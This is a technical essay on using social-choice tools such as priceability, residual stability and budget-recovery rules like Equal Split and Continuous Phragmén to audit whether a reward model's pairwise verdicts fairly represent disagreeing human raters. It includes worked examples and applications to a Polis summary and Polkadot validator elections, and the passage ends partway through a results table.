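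Pairs require no cutoff and no guesses about principles. They also match the comparisons raters make, which is a good reason to start with them.

### Four raters and six pairs

Suppose four raters judge six pairs. Three of them always agree, and the fourth always prefers the other response. The table shows what happens when a verdict's price is 1 and the budget is the smallest that covers the payments.

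| Verdicts for the majority and the dissenter | Smallest equal budget | Money left over | Priceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 2 | dissenter: 2 | no |
| 5–1 | 5/3 | dissenter: 2/3 | yes |
| 4–2 | 2 | majority: 2 in total | no |

In the 6–0 case, the three majority raters pay 2 each for the six verdicts. The dissenter has the same budget but buys nothing, so 2 units are left over, and residual stability allows only 1. In the 4–2 case, the dissenter pays 2 for two verdicts, so every rater needs a budget of at least 2. The majority raters together then have 2 units left after buying their four verdicts, which is also too much. A larger budget would only increase the leftovers in both cases. Only the 5–1 split works, with any budget from 5/3 to 2.

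Masařík and colleagues' basic proportionality axiom gives the same answer. Under this axiom, a group deserves $\ell$ verdicts if, for every set $T$ that other raters might propose, either $\ell$ verdicts that the whole group wants can be added to $T$, or the group's share of the raters exceeds $\ell/(|T|+\ell)$. With six pairs, the smallest $T$ that can leave too little room contains $7-\ell$ verdicts, so the share must exceed $\ell/7$. The majority, with three-quarters of the raters, therefore deserves five verdicts, and the dissenter, with one quarter, deserves one.

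A clean sweep requires more unequal budgets as the audit set grows. If the majority wins all $m$ pairs, its three members pay $m$ between them, so at least one needs a budget of $m/3$ or more. The dissenter can hold at most 1, so the budgets must differ by a factor of at least $m/3$, which is 2 for six pairs, 20 for sixty and 200 for six hundred. With three pairs or fewer, equal budgets can still support a sweep. If budgets are allowed to differ as a remedy, the gap between them reflects the size of the audit set as well as the treatment of the dissenter.

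### What it means to afford one more verdict

Residual stability is a test of whether a loser's supporters could afford another seat, but an audit set has no further seats. A losing response can win only if the verdict on its pair changes, so the test needs a new interpretation, which two published definitions provide.

The first approach treats the pairs as a sequence. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) presents Lackner and Maly's definition of perpetual priceability. Every decision costs 1. The common budget starts at zero and may rise in each round only until some alternative becomes affordable. An increase is wasteful if a smaller one would have paid for a different decision in that round.

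In the four-rater example, the majority can afford the first two pairs at budgets of 1/3 and 2/3, while the dissenter would need a budget of 1. Both sides can afford the third pair at a budget of 1, and whichever side loses it already has enough for the fourth. The majority then takes the last two pairs at budgets of 4/3 and 5/3, because the dissenter would need a budget of 2. The result is again 5–1, but only if the dissenter wins the third or fourth pair.

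That restriction makes little sense for an audit, because the order of the pairs is arbitrary. If the auditor shuffled them, the same 5–1 verdicts would pass only a third of the time. Chandak and colleagues leave an order-independent version to future work. They also prove that perpetual priceability protects groups that agree in every round but can give nothing to groups that agree in only some rounds, as most real groups of raters do.

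Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro (2024), in *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions*, consider all the decisions at once. They define being able to afford another purchase as being able to pay for a change to a decision. If a group disagrees with a verdict and the opposite verdict was possible, the group's unspent money must not exceed the verdict's price. This fits an audit set much better, because an outvoted rater with money left over can complain specifically that they could have paid what the other side paid for this verdict.

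The definition lets different decisions have different prices, which makes it too permissive for attribution. Each rater gets a budget equal to the number of pairs, here 6. In the 4–2 split, the three majority raters could together pay 4.5 for each of their four verdicts, and the dissenter could pay 3 for each of the other two. No rater has any budget left, so none can complain. Even a split that gives the majority one verdict and the dissenter five passes, with prices of 18 and 1.2. A 6–0 sweep still fails. The majority has only 18 to spend on six verdicts, so at least one costs 3 or less, and the dissenter has 6 unspent, which is more than that price.

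Requiring a common price solves this. If every pair can also be decided independently, Chingoma and colleagues' test becomes the same as residual stability, and only 5–1 passes. The original arithmetic still applies, with "could buy another seat" replaced by "could pay to reverse this verdict".

The verdicts aren't independent if the pairs share responses. Suppose the audit set compares response a with b, b with c, and a with c. A reward model that scores a above b and b above c must also score a above c, so reversing one verdict may force another to change. Masařík and colleagues prove that their adaptations of Phragmén's and Thiele's rules satisfy their proportionality axioms exactly when the constraints form a matroid. Roughly, this means that adding a new candidate never requires removing more than one old one. This is true of verdicts on separate pairs, but not of verdicts that must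 form a ranking.

Chingoma and colleagues show that some priceable outcome always exists under their looser definition, whatever the constraints. They find it with an auction in which groups reverse decisions by offering a higher price, and those who paid for the old decision get their money back. This guarantee no longer applies with a common price. An auditor can avoid the problem by using each response in only one pair.

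### Easy, repeated and unwanted verdicts

With the same raters and the same reward model, the choice of pairs can decide whether the model passes. If two more copies of a pair that the majority won are added to the 5–1 verdicts, the split becomes 7–1. This isn't priceable, because the majority needs budgets of 7/3 each, which leaves the dissenter with 4/3 unspent. Adding two copies of the pair that the dissenter won instead produces 5–3, which also fails.

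Exact copies are easy to remove, but an audit set may also contain fifty prompts that raise the same disagreement in slightly different words. There is no neutral way to decide how many should count. If the auditor samples pairs from the prompts that the model will handle in use, the weight of each disagreement at least reflects how common it is. The auditor should also fix the sample before seeing any verdicts.

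Pairs on which everyone agrees cause a less obvious problem. If all four raters prefer the same response on a seventh pair, perhaps because the other response contains a factual error, and the majority wins the remaining six pairs, the verdicts are priceable. With a budget of 2 each, the majority raters spend everything on the six disputed verdicts. The dissenter pays the full price of the seventh and keeps 1, which residual stability allows. The dissenter therefore loses every disagreement and pays alone for a verdict that everyone wanted, much like the small party in Phragmén's example of a joint candidate.

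Easy pairs of this kind are common. Peters quotes a survey that collected agreement rates of 63 to 77 percent, some between annotators and some between annotators and researchers. One solution is to split each verdict's price equally among the raters who approve it. Each majority rater then pays 2.25 and the dissenter pays 0.25, leaving the dissenter with 2, so the sweep fails again. Another solution is to leave unanimous pairs out of the audit set. This also helps with a difficulty Peters raises, that raters' choices mix judgments of quality with personal preferences and it's unclear what proportionality should mean for the mixture.

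Raters can pay only for verdicts they want, so a single verdict that no rater wants makes a price system impossible, however fair the rest are. A fitted reward model can produce such a verdict by scoring a response below another that every rater likes less. Counting these verdicts separately and pricing the others would be more informative than reporting only that the whole set has no price system.

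### Ballots that raters never filled in

The four raters judged every pair, but real raters see only a small fraction of the data. If each pair had one rater, nobody could buy a verdict that went against that rater. Raters with similar views also couldn't share costs, because they would never have judged the same pair. An auditor therefore has to collect new judgments on the whole audit set or predict the missing ones.

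A few answers can be enough to predict a rater's others if raters resemble one another. Freedman describes a method that learns a small set of reward functions from everybody's comparisons and represents each rater as a weighted mixture of them. Only the weights have to be estimated for a new rater, and Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough. Without shared functions, the task is harder. Chandak and colleagues had 13 comparisons per person from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. They judged these too few to fit accurate individual models, and fitted one model per country.

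In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) studied repeated votes in which some people were absent. Absences made influence less equal and left some voters dissatisfied for longer. When models trained on the absent voters' preferences voted on their behalf, most measures of fairness were no longer significantly different from those with full turnout. Shah and colleagues warn that a delegate trained on sparse or noisy data can still depart from the voter's real preferences.

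An audit is more sensitive to such errors, because priceability can depend on a single approval. It may also be biased toward finding too little dissent, because a method that describes each rater as a mixture of common patterns may miss unusual preferences and make raters with few recorded judgments look more like the majority than they are. An auditor could draw many sets of ballots from the predicted probabilities, rather than fill in each missing ballot with the likelier answer, and report how often the verdicts are priceable. This would show how uncertain the result is but wouldn't remove the bias.

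### What happens to strength of preference

A verdict records which response scored higher, but not by how much. A gap of 0.01 costs the same as a gap of 5, although the larger gap will usually affect the language model much more during training. The raters' approvals have the same limitation, since "A much better" counts the same as "A slightly better".

More detailed ballots don't help by themselves. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) points out that the usual definition of priceability distinguishes only between zero and positive scores, even when voters give numerical ones. Ignoring the size of positive scores can matter. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that training on numerical feedback aligned models better with people's preferences, and attributes the gain to prioritizing high-impact corrections. Training on simple comparisons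 weights every comparison equally.

An auditor could charge raters more for verdicts with larger score gaps, as participatory budgeting charges more for expensive projects. The auditor would have to fix the prices in advance, since freely chosen prices can make almost any split look fair. The auditor would also have to base them on score differences within a pair, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't make scores from different prompts comparable.

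### Can one fixed reward function be proportional?

A voting rule can give the dissenter a win on one pair to make up for losses on others. A reward model applies the same scoring function to every pair and keeps no record of which raters lost on earlier pairs, so it might be unable to produce a proportional set of verdicts.

A reward model's verdicts can't always be treated as things raters buy. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) considers linear rewards, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features. In one of its examples, three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in ascending or descending order, but not in any of the other four orders. Suppose the responses in each of the six audit pairs differ only in length, and the majority likes short responses while the dissenter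 likes long ones. A linear reward that distinguishes the responses at all gives all six verdicts to the majority or all six to the dissenter, and neither split is priceable.

The prospects are better with more features. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) study how to combine people's scoring functions into one. Each type of voter $i$ makes up a share $\alpha^{(i)}$ of the population and has a vector of feature weights $\theta^{(i)}$. The combined vector $\theta$ is proportional in the long run if every type agrees, on average, with at least a share $\alpha^{(i)}$ of the pairwise comparisons $\theta$ produces. For example, a type that makes up a quarter of the population should agree, on average, with at least a quarter of these comparisons.

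The usual way to combine the vectors is to take their arithmetic mean, but this can fail to represent a minority at all. If three-quarters of the voters have the vector $v$ and the rest have $-v$, the mean is $0.75v - 0.25v = 0.5v$, which ranks everything as the majority does, so the minority disagrees with the result on every pair. Pooled training, which in the idealised case ranks responses by Borda score, would also decide every pair in the majority's favour.

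Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean instead. Both means minimise a weighted sum of squared distances, but one measures straight-line distance and the other measures angles:

$$\theta_{\text{arith}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \alpha^{(i)} \lVert \theta - \theta^{(i)} \rVert^2, \qquad \theta_{\text{ang}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \alpha^{(i)}\, \angle(\theta, \theta^{(i)})^2$$

Here all vectors have length 1. Angles matter because, if the features are spread evenly in all directions, two scoring vectors at an angle of $\varphi$ degrees disagree on a fraction $\varphi/180$ of random pairs. In the example above, the angular mean lies 45 degrees from the majority's vector and 135 degrees from the minority's. The majority therefore agrees with 75 percent of the verdicts and the minority with 25 percent, which are exactly their shares.

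The main theorem states that the angular mean achieves long-run proportionality for all but exceptional sets of voters when the distribution of features is spherically symmetric (spread evenly in all directions). The theorem assumes that scoring is linear and that each voter's own vector is known. Pooled training does not learn these vectors, so the result shows what one function could achieve, not what existing reward models do. The angular mean is also harder to compute than the arithmetic mean. It has no known formula, and the search for it may not converge, although the arithmetic mean is often a good starting point.

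In the two-group example, the groups care about the same feature direction but want opposite things, so the angular mean has to tilt towards features that neither group cares about. The minority wins when a difference in those features outweighs the difference along the direction both groups care about, which happens mostly when that second difference is small. The minority gets 25 percent of the verdicts, but only about 15 percent when each verdict is weighted by the minority's own score gap. A price system that charges the same for every verdict would not reflect the difference between these two shares.

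A rule that is proportional over the long run may not be proportional in each batch of items. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed linear rule can always meet their per-batch standard, though the gap shrinks quickly as batches grow. In experiments on three sets of real preferences, the voters were fairly similar and every method tested was easily proportional. On subsets selected for more disagreement, the angular mean did substantially better than the arithmetic mean. It also performed well when the features weren't spherically symmetric. A voting rule that could adjust to each batch did better still, so using a single linear function sacrifices some proportionality.

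An experiment by Chandak and colleagues suggests that when people disagree, a pooled model can be far from proportional even if it is trained on the same amount of data from each group. They trained one model on equal numbers of Moral Machine answers from 197 countries, and also had a separate model for each country vote. On 100 decisions designed to produce strong disagreement, the pooled model made the same choice as approval voting 84 percent of the time. Five proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly between countries.

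Developers could also use several reward functions. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask how to represent many people's rankings with just a few. For example, if a third of people prefer one response to another, one of three output rankings should place the first response higher. They prove that this isn't always possible for every pair at once. With only one output ranking, their conditions apply only where everyone agrees, so they can't show whether a single reward model is proportional.

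Baharav and colleagues' standard applies to a single model, but it differs from priceability in ways that matter for attribution. It describes an average over infinitely many random pairs, whereas a price system explains a particular list of verdicts. In the four-rater example, the standard would require shares of 4.5 and 1.5 verdicts, which is impossible with six whole verdicts, while the price system allows a 5–1 split. The standard also gives full credit for agreement on easy pairs. If everyone agrees on 70 percent of the pairs, a minority of 25 percent meets its target on those pairs alone.

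The two methods differ even more in how they treat groups. Suppose there are 100 raters, 40 of whom enjoy emojis, and no two raters have exactly the same scoring vector. Each rater is then a separate type, entitled to agreement with the reward model on only 1 percent of comparisons. Under a price system, the 40 can pool their money on every pair where they want the same response, however much they differ elsewhere. The payments also show which verdicts each of them helped to buy, whereas the angular mean gives only an overall rate of agreement.

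## What do the budgets show when they are allowed to differ?

An equal-budget test can only pass or fail a reward model's verdicts. When a majority of raters wins every disputed pair in a long audit set, the verdicts fail, but the failure doesn't show which raters lost out or by how much. Boehmer and colleagues let budgets differ. They fix the price of every winner at 1, still require residual stability, and calculate each voter's budget from the ballots and the outcome. This is possible for any committee in which every winner has at least one supporter, however one-sided the result. They interpret a larger budget as greater influence.

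### Budgets, payments and residuals

A payment measures how much a voter contributed to one winner's selection. The residual measures influence that the voter held but couldn't use. The budget is the voter's total influence:

$$b_i = \sum_{c \in W} p_i(c) + r_i$$

Payments come to $|W|/n$ per voter on average, so a budget below that figure suggests that a voter is underrepresented.

Recovered budgets can also be read as voting weights. If each ballot counted in proportion to the voter's recovered budget, the committee would satisfy a weighted version of PJR+, one of the guarantees that priceability implies. The budgets therefore show how much voting power each voter would have needed for this outcome to be proportional.

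A voter may pay little because their group was denied a seat it deserved or because too few others share their preferences, and residuals help tell these cases apart. In the earlier three-seat election, 66 voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. If {a, b, c} wins, each of the 66 pays 1/22 and the other 34 pay nothing. Under residual stability, d's supporters can have at most 1 unspent between them, or 1/33 each, while e's lone supporter can have up to 1, enough to match the largest budget of 1/22. Only d's supporters then have a smaller budget than the rest. That seems right, because there were enough of them to deserve a seat and e's supporter was alone. If all residuals were zero, the 34 voters would look equally badly treated.

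Topping up budgets can also mislead. If {a, d, e} wins, e's supporter pays the full price of 1. Each of d's supporters pays only 1/33, but none of their approved candidates lost, so residual stability doesn't limit what they may keep. Raising their budgets to match the largest one gives them 1 each, while each of the 66 voters has only 1/33, yet d's supporters clearly didn't have 33 times as much influence. The budget of any rater who agreed with every verdict in an audit set would be inflated in the same way, so an auditor should report payments and residuals separately as well as the total.

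### One committee, several explanations

Even when equal budgets exist, we may learn little from them about how the outcome treats people. Boehmer and colleagues show this with an example of four voters and four winners. All four voters approve $c_1$ and $c_2$. Voters 1 and 2 also approve $c_3$, $c_4$ and $c_5$, while voters 3 and 4 also approve $c_6$, $c_7$ and $c_8$. The committee is $\{c_1, c_2, c_3, c_4\}$, so voters 1 and 2 approve all four winners, while voters 3 and 4 approve only $c_1$ and $c_2$.

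The table shows two equal-budget price systems for this committee, and a third system that splits every price equally among a winner's supporters.

| Voter | Equal budgets, first version | Equal budgets, second version | Prices split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 for $c_3$, 0.10 for $c_4$, keeps 0.45 | 0.50 each for $c_3$ and $c_4$ | 0.25 each for $c_1$ and $c_2$, 0.50 each for $c_3$ and $c_4$ |
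| 2 | 0.30 for $c_3$, 0.90 for $c_4$, 0.05 for $c_1$ | 0.50 each for $c_3$ and $c_4$ | same as voter 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 for $c_1$, keeps 0.30 | 0.50 each for $c_1$ and $c_2$ | 0.25 each for $c_1$ and $c_2$, keeps 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 for $c_2$, keeps 0.25 | 0.50 each for $c_1$ and $c_2$ | same as voter 3 |
| Budget | 1.25 each | 1 each | 1.50 for voters 1 and 2, 1 for voters 3 and 4 |

In the first version, voters 1 and 2 cast identical ballots, yet one keeps 0.45 and the other keeps nothing. The second version treats identical voters identically, but voters 3 and 4 pay for everything all four wanted. Voters 1 and 2 can then spend their whole budgets on their own candidates. Splitting prices equally makes this imbalance visible, since we would expect each side to get one candidate of its own if all four voters had equal influence.

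This election is laminar, meaning that for any two candidates, either their supporters don't overlap or one group of supporters contains the other. For laminar elections, Boehmer and colleagues think the right payments are clear: supporters should split each winner's price equally, and voters with the same ballot should have the same residual, which they call laminar-coherence. Most elections aren't laminar, so Boehmer and colleagues need conditions that apply more widely.

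### A stricter test of stability

Suppose ten voters fill one seat from two candidates. Voter 1 approves only the winner, voters 2 to 5 approve both candidates, and voters 6 to 10 approve only the loser. The loser has nine supporters and the winner has five. Equal budgets of 0.20 still work. The winner's supporters pay 0.20 each, and the other five voters keep a total of 1, which residual stability permits. But if everyone had equal influence, it would be hard to explain why the candidate with nine supporters lost.

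Boehmer and colleagues rule this out with 1-stability, which adds a condition to residual stability. Writing $S_c$ for the supporters of candidate $c$, it requires that for every loser $c$ and every winner $c'$,

$$\sum_{i \in S_c \cap S_{c'}} p_i(c') + \sum_{i \in S_c \setminus S_{c'}} r_i \le 1.$$

The condition concerns replacing $c'$ with $c$. Voters who approve both can move their payments from $c'$ to $c$ and be just as satisfied. Voters who approve $c$ but not $c'$ can contribute their unspent money. If these amounts total more than 1, the supporters of $c$ could pay for the swap and have money left over.

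In the ten-voter election, the four voters who approve both candidates offer 0.80 and the five who approve only the loser offer 1, so their total of 1.80 fails the test. No other equal budget would pass. With a common budget of $b$, voter 1 can pay at most $b$, so voters 2 to 5 must pay at least $1-b$. Voters 6 to 10 keep $5b$, which brings the total to at least $1+4b$.

Some committees have no price system that meets the conditions of stable priceability, even with unequal budgets. Every committee with supported winners has a 1-stable one, because splitting each price equally and setting all residuals to zero always produces one. That price system would not distinguish voters with a claim from voters without one, so Boehmer and colleagues add a condition called budget-averaging, which requires any voter whose budget is below $|W|/n$ to hold as much residual as 1-stability allows.

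### Three rules for choosing a price system

Many price systems can still satisfy these conditions, so an auditor needs a rule for choosing one. Boehmer and colleagues compare three.

Approximate Priceability uses a linear program to find, among all residual-stable price systems, one that minimises the total difference between budgets, $\sum_{i,j} |b_i - b_j|$. It finds equal budgets whenever they are possible, which is also its main weakness, because equal budgets can hide unequal outcomes. Suppose two voters both approve ten shared candidates, and each also approves ten of their own. If the shared candidates and voter 1's ten candidates win, the rule can charge voter 2 for all the shared ones and report a budget of 10 for each voter. As the four-rater example showed, unanimous pairs can similarly hide the fact that one side won every disputed pair, and one unanimous pair for every three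 disputed pairs is enough to make the budgets equal.

Equal Split divides each winner's price equally among its supporters and then adds residuals. It raises the smallest budgets first, stops raising a voter's budget when a further increase would break 1-stability, and never raises a budget above the largest one. The payments are easy to explain, but they treat all supporters alike, including those who would have been just as happy with another candidate.

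Continuous Phragmén adapts Phragmén's idea of voters who earn money at a constant rate. In the original rule, supporters buy a candidate all at once, so ties can make a big difference to who pays. Simply running that rule on the winners would also ignore the losers, and voters could save enough to violate residual stability. The new rule lets voters spend gradually and checks the losers as it goes. It works in four phases, repeating the first three until the voters have paid for every winner:

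1. **Planning.** Each voter directs their money to the approved winner that its supporters can finish paying for soonest, and splits it equally if there is a tie. The rule blocks a voter from spending or saving if doing so would break 1-stability. If that would block every supporter of an unpaid winner, the rule lets those supporters continue, because someone has to pay.
2. **Spending.** Every voter who isn't blocked earns at the same rate and spends according to the plan. Voters with no approved winners left to pay for save the money.
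3. **Pruning.** Letting blocked voters continue can break 1-stability. The rule restores it by reducing other voters' residuals in proportion.
4. **Topping up.** Once the voters have paid for every winner, the rule raises the smallest budgets wherever 1-stability permits, as in Equal Split.

The ten-voter election shows how differently the rules can assign influence.

| Voters | Approximate Priceability (one solution) | Equal Split | Continuous Phragmén |
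|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner only) | pays 0.20 | pays 0.20 | pays 0.56 |
| 2–5 (both candidates) | pay 0.20 each | pay 0.20 each | pay 0.11 and keep 0.11 each |
| 6–10 (loser only) | keep 0.20 each | keep 0.04 each | keep 0.11 each |

Under Continuous Phragmén, everyone earns at the same rate until each voter has 1/9. The loser's nine supporters could then afford to replace the winner, so the rule blocks them, and voter 1 has to pay the remaining 4/9 alone. This makes sense as an explanation because voters 2 to 5 would have been equally satisfied with the more popular candidate, so their preferences don't explain why that candidate lost.

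Equal Split can also assign unequal budgets where there seems to be no inequality. In an example with five voters and six candidates, two voters approve the odd-numbered candidates, two approve the even-numbered ones, and the fifth approves all six. Two candidates of each kind win. Equal Split gives the fifth voter a budget of 4/3, while nobody else can have more than 7/6, even though someone who approves every candidate has no effect on which of them win. Continuous Phragmén gives all five voters the same budget.

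The next table compares the rules on Boehmer and colleagues' main conditions.

| Condition | Approximate Priceability | Equal Split | Continuous Phragmén |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters in symmetrical positions have the same budgets and matching payments | no | yes | yes |
| Laminar-coherence | no | yes | yes |
| 1-stability | no | yes | yes |
| If a single winner isn't the most approved candidate, supporters who approve no most-approved candidate pay more | no | no | yes |
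| Equal budgets for a proportional committee in a laminar election | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal budgets if every voter approves exactly one winner and no loser has more support than a winner | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal budgets if all candidates play symmetrical roles and equally many of each type win | yes | no | yes |
| Unequal budgets if a group in a laminar election is more than one seat short | no | yes | yes |

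Equal Split and Continuous Phragmén also satisfy budget-averaging. Boehmer and colleagues treat most of these conditions as sanity checks, so failing one is a reason to distrust an explanation, but passing them all doesn't prove it right.

Continuous Phragmén runs in polynomial time, but the proven upper bound on its running time grows with the cube of the number of voters and the squares of the numbers of candidates and winners. Doubling the number of pairs in an audit set doubles both candidates and winners, which multiplies the bound by 16. Equal Split may therefore be more practical for a large audit.

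### Losing an approved winner can raise a budget

If a voter stops approving one of the winners, the committee represents that voter less well, so we might expect the voter's budget to fall relative to everyone else's. Boehmer and colleagues call this monotonicity, and none of the three rules satisfies it. They prove that no rule can combine it with 1-stability, budget-averaging, and equal budgets when each voter approves exactly one winner and no loser has more support than a winner.

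The proof uses five voters and two winners. Voters 1, 2 and 3 approve the first winner, and voters 4 and 5 approve the second. Voter 5 also approves three losers, sharing one with each of voters 1, 2 and 3. Every voter approves one more loser that only that voter supports. Each voter approves exactly one winner and no loser has more than two supporters, so all five budgets must be equal.

Now voter 4 stops approving the second winner, and voter 5 must pay the full price of 1. That payment alone could replace the second winner with a candidate whom voters 1 and 5 both approve, so 1-stability prevents voter 1 from keeping any money. The same goes for voters 2 and 3. Together these three voters pay 1 for the first winner, so at least one of them has a budget of 1/3 or less. Voter 4 approves only a personal candidate and may save up to 1, so budget-averaging requires voter 4 to have a budget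 of at least 2/5. Voter 4 therefore has a larger budget than a voter who still has an approved winner, despite having lost their own.

This limits the use of budgets for tracking raters over time. If a rater's budget rises after a developer retrains a reward model, the new model may still agree with that rater less often. An auditor would also have to check the payments and which verdicts changed.

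### What the smallest and largest budgets guarantee

The smallest budget has a direct connection to proportionality. For any $\alpha \ge 1$, Boehmer and colleagues show that if a residual-stable price system has

$$\min_i b_i > \frac{1}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{|W|}{n},$$

then the committee satisfies $\alpha$-PJR+. This relaxes a condition from *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (Brill and Peters, 2023) by making groups $\alpha$ times as large before they deserve anything. If at least $\alpha \ell n/|W|$ voters all approve the same losing candidate, the committee must contain at least $\ell$ winners whom someone in the group approves.

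The proof works like the earlier one for PJR. The group's budgets total more than $\ell$, and the group can have at most 1 left, so it must have helped pay for at least $\ell$ winners.

If three raters beat a fourth on all of 60 pairs, the average payment is 15 and the fourth rater's budget is at most 1. The guarantee then holds only for $\alpha$ above 15, so a group would need to be more than 15 times the usual size to be guaranteed anything.

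The largest budget limits overrepresentation. If no voter's budget exceeds $B$, then any $t$ winners must together have at least $t/B$ different supporters. So when the largest budget is small, no large part of the committee is supported only by a handful of voters.

Boehmer and colleagues also checked how budgets relate to EJR+, a stronger condition under which at least one member of a deserving group must approve $\ell$ winners. They generated 1,000 elections with 10 to 100 voters and 10 to 100 candidates, placed voters and candidates at random in a square, and let voters approve all candidates within a certain distance. They picked half of the candidates at random as the committee. Whenever a committee violated EJR+, Continuous Phragmén and Equal Split both produced a smallest budget below $|W|/n$. Approximate Priceability still gave equal budgets for many of these committees. Unequal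 budgets can also occur when a committee satisfies EJR+.

### Recovering hidden weights

If budgets measure influence, voters who had more influence should get larger budgets. Boehmer and colleagues tested this on the same kind of synthetic election. They picked a random point in the square and gave each voter a weight that fell with distance $d$ from it, following $\exp(-d^2/(2 \cdot 0.3^2))$. The weight was 1 at the point, about 0.61 at distance 0.3, and about 0.14 at distance 0.6. They chose the committee with a weighted version of the Method of Equal Shares. They then gave the explanation rules only the ballots and the committee, and measured the correlation between the recovered budgets and the hidden weights.

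When half of the candidates won, the correlation was above 0.7 in 65.3 percent of elections for Continuous Phragmén, 72.8 percent for Equal Split and 37.3 percent for Approximate Priceability. This ranking can change when the committee is smaller.

| Share of candidates who win | Approximate Priceability | Equal Split | Continuous Phragmén |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-eighth | 48.0% | 51.1% | 47.6% |
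| One-quarter | 57.1% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| One-half | 37.3% | 72.8% | 65.3% |

The last row is the most relevant to an audit set, where one of the two responses in every pair wins, and it is also where the choice of rule matters most. Equal Split did better than Continuous Phragmén throughout, although it is simpler and satisfies fewer conditions. Boehmer and colleagues discuss similar results from their proportionality test and suggest that residuals may matter more than payments in these elections, since both rules set residuals in much the same way.

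These are good results for a hard problem, but they wouldn't justify strong claims about individuals. A correlation of 0.7 means that budgets account for about half of the variation in weights, and correlations exceeded 0.9 in only 28.1 percent of elections for Equal Split and 11.9 percent for Continuous Phragmén. Some of the missing information can't be recovered by any method, because moving weight between two voters with identical ballots leaves the outcome unchanged under most voting rules.

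The way the experiment assigned weights probably helped too. Nearby voters had similar weights and similar ballots, so a whole neighbourhood gained or lost influence together. Weights unrelated to people's opinions would affect the outcome much less.

### Why this is weaker evidence for a reward model

The committees in the weight-recovery test were chosen by a proportional rule that gives voters virtual money to spend on candidates. The explanation rules then reconstructed budgets from those committees. This is a fair test of whether the explanation rules can recover influence from a process much like the one they assume, but pooled training of a reward model is a different process.

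*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learned voting mechanisms, also describes Bradley-Terry training on varied raters as similar to Borda voting, which favours broadly acceptable options. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a method proportional if the trained language model gives each response a probability of at least some fixed fraction of its share of first-place support. They prove that RLHF fails this test, however small the fraction, when training includes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. If 50.1 percent of raters prefer one of two responses, the language model then learns to produce that response every time.

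Recovered budgets need not match the weights that raters had in training. Suppose three raters always disagree with a fourth, and pooled training counts all four equally. The majority wins every pair, and after 60 pairs each of its members has a budget of 20, while the fourth rater has at most 1. If the developer counted the fourth rater's labels twice, the budgets would stay the same because the majority would still win every pair, but if the developer counted them four times, the fourth rater would win every pair.

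For such sharply opposed groups, budgets stay constant as the weights change, then jump. Real raters disagree in less regular ways, and a reward model that learns from limited data can't fit every pair separately, so the relationship may be smoother in practice. A more relevant experiment would train many reward models with known weights on different raters' comparisons and check whether the recovered budgets follow those weights.

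Any such test needs each rater's own ballot. Kim and colleagues show that the share of people who favour each response can't be worked out from pairwise preference rates alone. For example, if half of the raters rank three responses a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if half rank them b, a, c and half rank them c, a, b. But b is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of half the raters in the second. Pooling the ratings would produce the same training data in both cases, so the reward model couldn't reflect the difference.

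Budgets can still describe how well a set of verdicts represents the raters, but an auditor can't infer from unequal budgets that the developer favoured some people's data.

### Auditing a summary

Boehmer and colleagues also applied their method to an algorithm that wasn't designed to be proportional. They took 75 statements that residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, had posted on Polis, an online platform for public discussion. LSA, a standard summarisation algorithm, picked ten to represent the rest. They treated each of the 75 statements as both a voter and a candidate, with each voter approving the statements most similar to it, as measured by a language model's text embeddings.

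The summary was unbalanced. Infrastructure and transit made up 21 percent of the statements, but none of the ten chosen statements was about them. Urban planning and the environment made up 16 percent of the statements but half of the summary, and education and youth made up 9 percent of the statements but 30 percent of the summary.

Under Equal Split, the average budget was 0.12 for infrastructure, 0.27 for urban planning and 0.29 for education. Under Continuous Phragmén, the averages were 0.12, 0.25 and 0.36. Both rules therefore showed which topics the summary had neglected. They also showed specific concerns, such as traffic flow and better internet services, that were common in the discussion but had little place in the summary. Approximate Priceability showed much less of this, as all its budgets were at least 0.18 and all but five were at most 0.25.

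This is closer to auditing a reward model than the weight-recovery test is, because the auditors explained an outcome that no proportional voting rule had produced. But it is a small proof of concept. It had no true weights to compare the budgets with, and the approvals depended on the embedding model and a chosen similarity threshold. Boehmer and colleagues found some approvals that looked wrong.

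The size of a budget is also hard to interpret. Infrastructure had no statement in the summary, yet its average budget of 0.12 was only slightly below the average payment of 0.13. Unspent money and approval of statements on other topics can keep a group's budget close to normal even when the summary has no statement on the group's own topic. Comparing a topic's budget with those of other topics is therefore more informative than comparing it with the average payment.

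### When the budgets are already known

Sometimes the intended distribution of power is public and unequal, and the question is whether the outcome reflects it. On Polkadot, a blockchain network, token holders elect the validators who add new blocks to the chain, and each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it. In *Approval-Based Committee Voting in Practice*, Boehmer, Brill and colleagues (2023) collected 496 of these elections, with 18,202 to 48,025 voters each. On average, the 31 largest voters had more voting power than all the others combined.

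They set each voter's budget equal to the voter's weight and measured how close the committee came to being priceable. A linear program finds the price system in which the leftover money of the best-funded loser's supporters exceeds the price by the least. The priceability gap is that excess divided by the price. A gap of 2 means that even in this system, some loser's supporters have three times the price left over. A negative gap means that the committee is priceable and every loser's supporters have less than the price left over.

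The table shows the average results for committees of 300 chosen by six different rules.

| Voting rule | Priceability gap | Losers whose supporters hold more than the price |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting (most approvals by weight) | 6.21 | 124 |
| Satisfaction approval voting (each voter's weight split among approved candidates) | 7.14 | 117 |
| Sequential version of Thiele's rule | 0.53 | 12 |
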